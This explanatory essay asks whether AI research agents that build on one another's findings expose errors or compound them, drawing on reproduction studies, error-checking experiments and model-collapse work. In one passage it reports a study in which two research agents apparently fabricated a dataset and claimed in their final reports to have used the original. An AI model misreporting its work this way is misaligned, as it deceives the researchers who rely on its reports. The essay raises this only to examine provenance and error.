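# Whether AI systems building on AI-generated findings expose or compound errors

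## How one AI result comes to rest on another

An AI research agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as reading papers, picking a hypothesis, writing and running the code for an experiment, and writing up the results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if the system, not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the work. Such agents now produce many findings, and other agents have begun to use them as premises, code, scores to beat and training material. Some of the findings are false. Whether their use by other agents exposes or multiplies the errors depends a good deal on how one result comes to rely on another.

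### What the agents produce and where it goes

Some agents do only one part of the research. Co-Scientist, described in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. AlphaEvolve, from the same company, writes many candidate programs for a problem, scores them, keeps the best and creates new ones from those. Other agents carry a project from idea to manuscript. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists both kinds. It includes AI Scientist-v2, which had three workshop-length papers go into double-blind review, and a system by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that repeatedly rewrites a small model's training code to improve its result on a fixed measure.

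AI systems can produce many papers quickly and at low cost. In *The Parallel Science Project*, Claude (an AI model) and the Denario Core Team (2026) put the cost of their example papers at anywhere from under one dollar to a few dollars each. In *AiraXiv*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) cite a fully automated system that can produce more than 100 papers in about ten days.

Some AI-generated results enter the ordinary scientific literature. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, without knowing that a machine had written them (people had helped to varying degrees). Companies also publish results themselves. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) in a public code repository, and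 it withdrew three of them for errors less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Companies use other results from their agents directly in their own work. AlphaEvolve, for example, helped design Google's next generation of AI chips.

Some preprint servers are made for agents. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *aiXiv*, arguing that traditional journals and conferences were often reluctant to take machine-written work. On AiraXiv, the platform of Pan and colleagues, agents can use a machine interface to submit papers, read others, fetch reviews, comment and post revised versions. It served a 2025 conference that drew 114 submissions, 82 of them AI-generated. Human experts made the final decisions and accepted 31.7% of the AI-generated papers and 50% of the human-written ones. Outside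 such events, AI reviews on AiraXiv are only advice to the author and cannot keep a paper out. Parallel ArXiv, the server of the Parallel Science Project, lists a new paper 60 to 90 seconds after an agent publishes it, and no person looks at it first. In April 2026 its builders were still working on the interface that would let other agents search the collection and build on it. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes the later MoltJournal, where agents earn the right to publish by writing adequate reviews. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first conference with AI systems as both main authors and reviewers.

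On a few platforms, AI agents already work on each other's unfinished results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents one such platform, EinsteinArena, which offers open mathematical problems, a public scoring program for each, a table of the best solutions so far and a discussion board. Any agent can download the leading solution and continue from it.

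### Four kinds of downstream use

An upstream result is an earlier finding that later work relies on, and downstream use is the later work's reliance on it. Downstream use can take four forms, which differ in how much strain they put on the upstream result. Strain here means how likely it is that something visibly fails if the result is false.

An error in a claim is hardest to notice when later work only cites the claim as a premise. In November 2026 OpenAI posted a preprint which, as Torres reports, claims that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n, and it appears in the running times of many other algorithms. An agent that substitutes 9/4 into such a running time gets a better bound on paper. If the true exponent is higher, nothing in the agent's own work will reveal the error. It can surface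 only when somebody tests a conclusion that depends on the premise, which may happen several papers later or never.

Running a result's code or method tests it harder. One EinsteinArena problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping; the record stood at 593. One agent had posted an arrangement of 594 spheres with slight overlaps. Another, KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement, changed the formula it was minimising, and reduced the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that the numbers describing the arrangement were very close to integers, and rounding them gave an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues later had agents extend the method to 604 spheres. If the borrowed arrangement had been a dead end, the optimisation would have stalled, and KawaiiCorgi would have known something was wrong.

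Code can run without error and still not show what its author claimed. A failed run is also weak evidence that a result is false, because runs can fail for mundane reasons. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package that agents can execute, containing the code, the raw evidence and a log of approaches that didn't work. In tests on two benchmarks, the package raised the rate of successful reproduction from 57.4% to 64.4%, but more than a third of attempts still failed.

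A result can also supply a metric for others to optimise. For the sphere problem, EinsteinArena adopted a score that the AlphaEvolve work had suggested, the total overlap across all pairs of spheres, which is exactly zero for a valid arrangement. The agents reduced the overlap so far that ordinary computer arithmetic, with its 16 or so digits, could no longer distinguish an almost valid arrangement from a valid one, and Bianchi and colleagues had to rewrite the scoring program to work with 80 digits. This use strains a result more than any other, because a search for good scores tends to end up wherever they are easiest to get, and that is often a flaw in the metric. Such a flaw shows up as a very good score, so someone has to check the scores that look best.

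Finally, a model can train on the result. Ding and colleagues point to theorem-proving systems that state conjectures and prove them in a cycle, while a proof-checking program rejects invalid proofs during training. Without such a program, training barely tests the results, because a run takes in thousands of them together and does not stop at a false one. The trained model's answers don't identify the results that shaped them, so a user who finds a wrong answer cannot trace it to its source.

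### Why building on a result might find it out

If a reported effect is not real, a laboratory that plans its next experiment around it will get nothing and go back to see why. People often say that false results in human science do not last for this reason, and Google DeepMind invokes the philosopher Karl Popper, for whom science advances by conjectures and refutations. But as the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906, an experiment never tests an earlier result alone. It tests the result together with the instrument, the code, the purity of the sample and whatever else the experimenter took for granted, and a failure shows only that at least one of these is wrong. In the sphere problem, the rounding method carried the agents from 594 spheres to 600 fairly easily and then stopped working. Nothing was wrong with the 594-sphere result; an agent had to look in a larger algebraic space to reach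 604. Someone with less patience, or a less exact way of checking the 594-sphere result, might have blamed that result instead.

### Four outcomes

When an agent uses an upstream result that is false, one of four things happens:

1. The error is exposed: the agent shows that the result is wrong and records this where other users can see it.
2. The agent notices and silently works around the error.
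3. The agent misses the error, and no harm follows.
4. The agent misses the error and produces new false results because of it. The error compounds.

Each use of a false result has its own outcome, so the same result can have all four outcomes across different users. A hypothetical chain of four findings illustrates this.

In finding 1, an agent reports that adding a set of mathematics exercises to the training text raises the test score of a one-billion-parameter language model by 6 points. The exercises actually teach the model nothing. Its score rises because a few hundred of them are test questions, and it has memorised the answers. A second agent trains a model ten times larger on the same exercises and publishes finding 2. A third derives a general rule, finding 3, from the numbers in findings 1 and 2. A fourth uses that rule to optimise a training plan, finding 4.

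Suppose the second agent tests its larger model on fresh questions and the gain disappears. It searches the exercises, finds the test questions among them, and attaches a correction to finding 1. This exposes the error, so the third and fourth agents start from a gain of zero.

The second agent might instead notice that the gain disappears, switch to a different set of exercises that does help, and report only that the new set worked. Finding 2 is then true, but Finding 1 remains uncorrected in the archive. The third agent reads both and may well fit its rule to one true number and one false one.

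In another version, the second agent only measures how long the larger model takes to train on text of this kind. Its timings are right whatever the exercises teach. If the third agent's rule and the fourth agent's plan concern only training time, they are sound too, though the error remains for the next user.

Suppose now that the second agent uses the original test. The larger model memorises more of the answers and gains 9 points, which seems to confirm finding 1. The third agent infers from the gains of 6 and 9 points that every tenfold increase in size adds 3 points, and predicts a gain of 12 for a model with a hundred billion parameters. The fourth agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted gain under this rule and recommends replacing much of the ordinary training text with exercises. All three new findings are false, even though every step after the first could be free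 of mistakes. The write-up of finding 4 need not mention the test that the whole chain depends on.

The next reader will find the same error unless someone has exposed it. OpenAI's withdrawal of three preprints is a small real case of exposure, but silent workarounds are hard to count because the write-up doesn't mention them. A write-up can also misreport the work itself. In a study reported by Undark, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues tested two research agents and found that both apparently sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and stated in the final report that they had used the original. Provenance, the record of which data, code and earlier claims a finding rests on, would reveal such a substitution. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to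 retrace a run.

### Correlated errors, outside checks and closed loops

In the worst version of the chain, the second agent made the same mistake as the one before it. Errors are correlated when different systems tend to go wrong on the same cases, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. If two systems each err on a fraction p of cases and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. With p at 10%, independent systems (ρ = 0) are both wrong on 1 case in 100. This rises to 5.5 in 100 at ρ = 0.5 and 10 in 100 at ρ = 1, where the second system adds nothing. An error that none of the checking systems can detect is called a shared blind spot.

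The size of ρ between actual models has to be measured, but builders of agent platforms worry about it. Ada Fang, who leads a Harvard platform on which agents criticise one another's research, warns in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) that AI models can be very alike and tend to agree with each other. MoltJournal draws its review panels from different model families where it can.

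An outside check is a test whose outcome does not depend on an AI system's judgement, so a second agent's favourable review does not count, however good that agent is. Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, provides an outside check. A program's measured output can also be one, as can a laboratory measurement. For example, when Co-Scientist proposed three existing drugs against liver scarring, assays with live human liver cells showed that two of them blocked it.

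A process is a closed loop when AI systems propose, test, interpret and build on results without any outside check. Builders of robotic laboratories use the term more broadly, for any cycle that runs without a person in it, even if an instrument's measurement determines the result. The worst version of the invented chain is a closed loop. Fresh test questions with known answers would have provided an outside check.

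There are three views of what happens when AI agents rely on one another's findings. One is that fast and exhaustive reuse exposes errors, because so many agents use each finding in so many ways that a false one soon fails visibly. Another is that reuse compounds errors, because the agents that use a finding resemble the agent that produced it and are prone to the same mistakes. The third is that errors are exposed if there is an outside check somewhere along the chain and accumulate if there isn't, regardless of how fast findings are reused or how many agents use them.

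## The case that reuse exposes errors

It is hard to find anyone who argues in full that reuse exposes errors, but parts of the argument appear in several places. Google DeepMind expects stronger models to draw on findings buried in papers, connect work from different fields and catch their own errors as they go. The company does not conclude that reuse will expose errors in general, because it expects refutation to stay slow and expensive wherever it requires a laboratory. Together, though, the parts make a good argument.

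### Why agents might do this better than people

Cost is a large part of why people rarely rerun each other's work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of about $365 for reproducing one economics study, and about $750 per article for the work of the American Economic Association's data editors. Agents are much cheaper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) was an open exercise in which people had coding agents rerun papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The first 750 participants to apply each got $20 in computing credit. Reading a paper for mistakes costs even less. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues had an AI system do it for under $0.50 a paper. At these prices an agent could check most computational results before using them, although rerunning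 a result that took a month on a thousand processors would still be expensive.

Agents can also use the same result many times in different settings. This helps with Duhem's problem, which is that a single failure could come from an error in anything the experimenter relied on. If twenty projects fail and the only thing they share is one upstream result, that result is the most likely cause. Someone has to compare the failures, but that would be fairly easy if the agents published to a common archive.

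A contradiction between two sources can go unnoticed for decades if nobody consults both. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites* compared three major reference works and found that they disagreed on the boiling points of more than half of 73 common chemicals, sometimes by enough to affect calculations. An engineer who looks up a value in only one of them has no reason to suspect it, but an AI agent could check all three every time.

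Finally, an agent has no promotion at stake and no old paper of its own to defend. A researcher who refutes a colleague's paper may get little credit and some ill will. *Position* (2025) calls on machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, arguing that flawed papers, some of them prize-winning, waste the time of those who build on them and encourage others to be less rigorous. The company that runs an agent may well have a stake in the result, so this argument works best for agents whose operators don't care how the check turns out.

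### The arithmetic of repeated use

Suppose that each use of a false result exposes the error with probability d, and that the uses are independent. One use leaves the error unexposed with probability 1 − d, and k uses all do so with probability (1 − d)^k. The probability that at least one of them exposes it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − d)^k.

With d = 0.2 and k = 20, the chance that at least one user finds the error is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 98.8%, even though each user misses it four times out of five. The view is attractive because it needs many users but doesn't require them to be good at checking. But the result is sensitive to d.

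| Chance that one use exposes the error (d) | Chance of exposure after 20 uses | Uses needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 21 |
| 0.05 | 64.2% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 18.2% | 459 |

Even when d is 0.2, the first exposure comes at the fifth use on average. Four users have relied on the false result by then, and the correction still has to reach them.

The formula also requires an agent to both notice the error and record it, so d is the product of two probabilities. An agent may not record an error it notices, because working around it silently takes less work than writing a refutation. If agents notice a false result 40% of the time and record half of what they notice, d is 0.2. If they record only a tenth, d falls to 0.04, and twenty uses expose the error 56% of the time.

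Independence is the more doubtful assumption. It requires the twentieth user to be as likely to catch an error as the first, even after nineteen others have missed it, which isn't true if the users share a blind spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting key passages, and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71. Three independent attempts at that rate would together catch about 98, but when Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, the repeat runs found nothing new.

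Pooling the reviews from all the different systems raised the total to 93, which supports the view that reuse exposes errors. But if the eleven systems Litvak ranks had erred independently, together they would have missed far fewer than one error in 100, and they missed seven. All seven were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (a public plan filed before the data come in) and about having reported every measure, and no system's review pointed out that they were missing. So k should count users that differ from one another. A thousand copies of one model, each doing the same thing with a result, may expose few more errors than a single copy would.

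### Errors that AI systems have found at scale

There is good evidence that AI systems can find many errors when told to look for them. Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to examine 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and one journal. One model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and figures that contradict the text, and a second removed false alarms from the list. The average number of mistakes flagged in a NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer papers don't fully explain the increase.

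These counts include some flags that are wrong. The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held everywhere, 5.9 flags would correspond to about five real mistakes found and about three more missed. Most of the mistakes found were minor. But in one 2020 paper on optimal control, three of the four main theoretical results failed because of a single invalid step. A theorem in a 2021 paper on graph neural networks was false as stated, and a human reviewer built a counterexample.

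Some of these errors had been in print for years. A 2018 paper on word embeddings gives the size of its dataset as 30 million pairs, when the true figure is about 0.3 million. The published text still had the wrong number when the checker read it, so any use people had made of the paper had not led to a correction there. Supporters of the view can reply that agents will use papers far more often than people do, but the example suggests that d is very small for some errors.

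A check can also become a permanent tool. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) describes how the chemist Mathias Christmann used AI language models to help write a script that checks mass measurements, which chemists use to confirm a compound's formula. He ran it on more than 3,000 papers from the journal *Organic Letters*, and only 40% had error-free measurements. Anyone can run such a script on the next paper with almost no effort, and its arithmetic does not depend on a language model.

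However, reading a paper cannot show whether its experiments work, and in 2026 two projects had agents rerun them. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that researchers at SAI Labs used agents to check 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation. The agents extracted the main claims, downloaded the supporting material, reran experiments where they could and compared the results with the published ones. Ninety-two papers had at least five testable claims, and the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of these.

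They passed a lower threshold in 34 of the 92 papers, but news accounts define that threshold differently. Qazinform gives it as more than two claims, and Inc. Russia as more than two out of every five. For a paper with five claims, both definitions require at least three. For a paper with twenty, Qazinform's requires at least three and Inc. Russia's at least nine. The upper threshold is a percentage, which makes Inc. Russia's version somewhat more likely. Under either definition, most of the papers missed the threshold, and a conference reserves its oral slots for a small share of the papers it accepts.

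It is much less clear how many of the unreproduced claims are false, since an agent can fail because a file is missing or because the agent itself made a mistake. In the Hugging Face exercise, several teams worked on many of the same papers, which gives some idea of how far a single failure can be trusted. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. The agents fully reproduced 266 papers. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

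This is probably the closest example so far of the formula in practice. Each paper had about three attempts on average, made by different people, and the process included recording them in public logbooks. It also shows that twenty uses of a result might produce many partly contradictory reports. Someone then has to work out which team was right before the error counts as exposed.

### Teams with and without AI

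Brodeur and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that provides less favourable evidence about AI checkers. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team received an article from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. The organisers had already found coding errors in the articles but did not tell the teams what they were. Teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

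Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the work and people mostly passed files back and forth. These people were not supposed to read the article or look at the code, and the organisers relied on their honesty.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
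| Major errors found, average per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, average per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

AI-assisted teams clearly beat AI-led ones at reproducing results, and the small gap between AI-assisted and human-only teams could easily be chance (p = 0.77). The gap in finding major errors, meaning those that could affect an article's claims, is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.006). Teams with ChatGPT to help them found fewer than half as many as teams without it. The AI-led teams mostly missed errors, which lowers d, and did not raise noticeably more false alarms than the others.

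It is uncertain how far this still applies. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. By June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues were citing CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific code, as an example of a benchmark whose accuracy scores had saturated.

A newer comparison found the opposite, with AI models catching more flaws than human reviewers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a preprint by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California, which gave 15 language models the material from a 2008 study. In that study, 607 human reviewers read three clinical trial papers with planted methodological flaws and found 27% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and even the weakest model found more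 than half. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because they weren't asked to list every flaw and many may have stopped at the first one bad enough to reject the paper. The best result on 58 other trials, published in 2026, was 99%, so the models' success does not seem to depend on the old papers.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though. Litvak had to throw out his first batch because the models found them too easily. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, tested models on 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and no model found much more than a fifth of them. Today's models would presumably do better, but it is hard to guess how much better from tests with planted errors, especially since errors that survive in the literature are ones that authors and reviewers have already missed.

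### From deliberate checks to ordinary use

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems instructed to look for errors, and most of it concerns papers that people wrote, with or without help from AI. One partial exception is *ORCHID* (2026), a materials dataset in which machine readers assigned some of the names taken from handbook diagrams. Its builders compared the results with independent thermodynamic assessments, and the disagreements exposed two systematic faults in the labelling. Separate audits found other recurring errors, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius stored as kelvin. But the builders were also deliberately looking for errors, before they released the dataset.

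In the formula, d is the chance that an agent exposes an error while using a result for some other task. Litvak's 71% and the 60% from Bianchi and colleagues are not estimates of d, because neither was measured during ordinary use. The view that reuse exposes errors therefore also requires that ordinary use expose them often enough.

The best support for that claim comes from chemistry. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. The model's predictions kept differing from values in a widely used reference database that goes back more than 75 years. Pios assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database. The model also led him to a typo in an older paper and to some inaccurate measurements, about a century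 old, that modern reference works had copied.

Chemists have known for some time that reusing data to train a model can expose errors in the data. A model that fits many values at once learns how a property depends on a molecule's structure, so an entry that breaks the pattern stands out. *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements* (2011) built on an earlier method that used neural networks to detect errors in handbooks. In *Predicting physical properties of alkanes with neural networks* (2019), the researchers picked out entries more than two standard errors from the expected value, traced the flash points of a run of long-chain alkanes to the original source, and found them wrong. After they removed these entries, the model's predictions matched the remaining data almost perfectly. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Network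 Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, likewise found that their model identified errors in its input data during training.

*Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) illustrates how such errors arise. One of the model's worst predictions was for a molecule whose listed solubility was actually that of a decomposition product. For another molecule, the literature had two values that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and the database contained the one further from the prediction. Checking all of the roughly 17,000 molecules by hand would have been impractical, but the model's worst predictions gave the researchers a short list to check first.

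Reuse did expose errors in these cases, but under favourable conditions. The property is a number, related substances provide comparisons, and most of the data are right. If the same mistake ran through most of the database, the model would learn it as part of the pattern. A theorem, or a claim about the effect of a drug, often has no similar set of related results to check it against.

The boiling points also show that some kinds of use barely test a result. Chemists rely on such values to identify substances and plan distillations, as Inc. Russia notes, yet the errors survived for decades. By then k must have been very large, but d was close to zero because looking up a number and putting it into a calculation almost never exposes an error. The errors came to light only when someone used the data in a way that could contradict the wrong values.

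Even then, the misfit exposed errors only because Pios took it seriously enough to look up old papers. An agent whose goal is the most accurate model could instead drop the entries that didn't fit as outliers. Its predictions might even improve, but the database would stay unchanged.

A supporter of the view could accept all this and propose that agents combine the two by deliberately checking each finding before they use it. If one user in ten runs a check that catches 60% of errors and records what it finds, d is 0.06, and twenty uses have a 71% chance of exposing an error. If every user did so, two uses would have an 84% chance. The checks would have to differ from one another, given what happened when Litvak reran the same models. Some checks could also come before publication. Qazinform reports that 35% of 733 surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026 said Google's Paper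 Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts.

If agents have to check a finding before they build on it, the checks expose most of the errors, rather than the reuse itself. And agents asked to replicate a result don't necessarily check it well. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent check whether the evidence it has generated supports the claims of the paper it is replicating. Hans and Bilionis had to build a workflow that turns each claim into a target and makes the agent record the evidence for it. An agent that is only building on a paper has no such list of targets and may never look at most of the paper's claims.

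## The case that reuse compounds errors

An agent can check every claim in a paper and still miss a false one if it is prone to the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the paper. This is central to Emmanuel Jeannot's argument in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that automated science may compound its errors. Jeannot, who works at the French computing institute Inria, accepts that AI can greatly speed up research, but he worries that AI systems may come to both produce the results and check them.

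### Checkers that resemble the producers

The people who check a result usually have different equipment, training and incentives from the people who produced it. Jeannot thinks science corrects itself because these differences make the two groups' errors largely uncorrelated, so one group's mistake tends to conflict with the other's findings. In a closed loop, AI agents handle every stage, from forming the hypothesis to validating the result. If they all run on the same model, no stage independently checks the hypothesis for bias, yet the result appears to have passed several independent checks.

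Replication can fail in the same way. Jeannot expects AI systems to produce far more results than people can replicate, which would leave most of the replication to other AI systems. If those have the same architecture as the original, he argues, a successful replication only echoes the first result. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem within a single system, in which an agent stores an early error in memory as an assumption, comes across it later, and takes it for corroboration.

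Jeannot also expects outside criticism to weaken. Science may split into a fast, well-funded automated part and a slower human part, whose researchers would lack the access they need to challenge the automated results. AI systems could also write, review, accept and cite papers among themselves. He compares this to the replication crisis in psychology and medicine, where many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In that crisis, at least, independent replications eventually exposed the faulty methods that whole fields had shared.

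The essay reports no measurements and is a little generous to human science. Human checkers can share errors too, as when modern reference works copied the inaccurate century-old measurements. Jeannot also lists freedom from confirmation bias and disciplinary blind spots among the advantages of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI agents all share systematic blind spots. Both could be true if AI systems have different blind spots from people, so that they check human work well but miss each other's errors. That would fit the evidence that AI systems find many errors in papers people wrote, but those results would then be weak evidence of how well they check AI-generated findings.

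### Scientific monocultures

Two years earlier, Messeri and Crockett (2024) gave a related warning in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They think AI could make science like a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but can be wiped out by one pest. This could happen in two ways. Researchers may favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools, and the tools may replace people from many different backgrounds with a single standpoint that looks neutral.

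Errors can compound when researchers adopt AI tools that others built. Building such a tool involves dozens or hundreds of judgements, such as which data to train it on and what to measure in place of something nobody can observe directly. Teams that lack the resources to build their own tool inherit these choices, often without knowing about them. If the tool becomes the standard way to study a question, researchers may never try the alternative that would have exposed a flaw in it. Messeri and Crockett were writing about people who use AI tools, but reuse extends further when AI agents build on each other's findings.

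Later work gives the warning mixed support. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and scientists engaged with one another 22% less in the work that followed the AI papers. The AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data. Most of them used older kinds of machine learning, so the results for language models are preliminary.

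*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, found that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how researchers use it. The two findings are compatible, since individual papers can be more novel even if together they cover a narrower range of work. But neither study measured errors. Narrowing could make false results harder to catch, because fewer methods would be available to contradict them, or easier, because more people would be doing work similar enough to encounter them.

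*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tested the warning in a simulation. Each research team's strategy was a list of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision could depend on several others. An AI system advised the teams on some of the decisions. Giving every team the same advice helped only if those decisions were largely separate from the rest and the teams relied on the advice moderately. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only in the same narrow conditions, but tailoring advice to each team helped in a much wider range of conditions.

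Real agents may be less uniform than the warning suggests. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. Codex matched the human teams in the variety of its methods. Claude Code tried about three times as many statistical models, with 1,058 usable estimates in total. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

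However, when the agents had to combine several survey questions into one scale, both differed from human practice in the same direction. The researchers suspect that both agents tend to choose a more uniform set of questions. Separately, when the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates barely changed. An agent that reads only the conclusion of such a paper adopts a claim that the paper's estimates do not support.

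### Errors along a chain

Even without shared blind spots, small errors add up when each finding relies on the one before. Suppose nobody checks the findings, and each has a 95% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right. The chance that all n findings are right is then 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% for 20 findings.

| Chance that a step is right, given sound inputs | All 5 steps right | All 10 right | All 20 right | All 50 right |
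|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

For a 20-step chain to be free of errors 90% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.5% of the time. If agents check every step and find and fix 60% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2%, and 67% of 20-step chains are free of errors.

The 36% is the chance that every step is right. The final finding is true somewhat more often than that, because some errors don't affect later steps. The 36% would also be higher if the agent were right on 95% of all tasks but its mistakes were concentrated in a few topics that it always gets wrong. Then 95% of single-topic chains would be entirely right, and the rest would be wrong at every step. Correlated errors like these make a long chain more likely to be right, but they also make it much harder for a similar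 agent to notice when a chain is wrong.

A bigger objection is that most findings do not depend on one long chain. The claim that a drug lowers blood pressure may rest on animal experiments, several clinical trials and what is known about its chemistry, and it could survive the loss of any one of these. If a conclusion has three separate 20-step lines of support, each with a 64% chance of containing an error, and needs only one of them, the chance that at least one is entirely right is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. The lines may also disagree, which gives someone a reason to look for the error.

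But this works only if the lines are separate. If all three share their first ten steps, the 74% falls to 56%. The immigration study's conclusions rest on well over a thousand estimates, so a mistake in one would hardly matter, but a serious fault in the survey data they share could affect them all. An agent that finds three papers in agreement may not realise that all three depend on the same dataset.

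### How a false result gets into the next model

A false result can also spread without anyone citing it. An agent publishes the result, and a developer includes the paper in the training data for its next model, which learns to treat the claim as likely. Agents that run on that model then propose hypotheses and design experiments that assume the claim is true, and their papers go into the training data for the model after that. Jeannot calls this reingestion, and he fears it could let research drift away from reality without any single step appearing to be the cause.

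Retraining can also make one agent's mistake harder for other agents to catch. At first, only the agent that made the mistake accepts the false result, and others might well catch it. Once developers train a new model on the paper reporting that result, every agent that runs on the model is inclined to make the same mistake. If several companies train on the same literature, even agents from different companies may share that tendency.

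It is unclear how strongly one false paper affects a model, since the training data may also contain papers that contradict it, and developers filter what they use. Jeannot gives no example of a false result completing this loop. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on other models' output.

### Models trained on model output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models progressively deteriorate when each generation learns from text that the previous one produced. They call this model collapse. The models lose rare things first. If something has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one example and a model generates a million examples, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of them, in which case the next model cannot learn it from them. In the later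 stages, the models' output becomes much less varied and has little resemblance to the original data.

The main experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) started with a small language model, OPT-125m, trained on Wikipedia articles. That model generated a new dataset of the same size, which was used to train the next generation, and so on. With no original data after the first generation, the models became worse at predicting the original text. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, the models deteriorated only slightly.

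In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that replacing all the old data with each generation is unrealistic, since people don't delete the existing internet when they add AI-generated text to it. They trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories, and compared replacing the data with each generation's output to adding that output to all the earlier data. The models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated. Models that generate molecular structures gave similar results. Models that generate faces still got worse with accumulation, though much more slowly, and lost details such as glasses.

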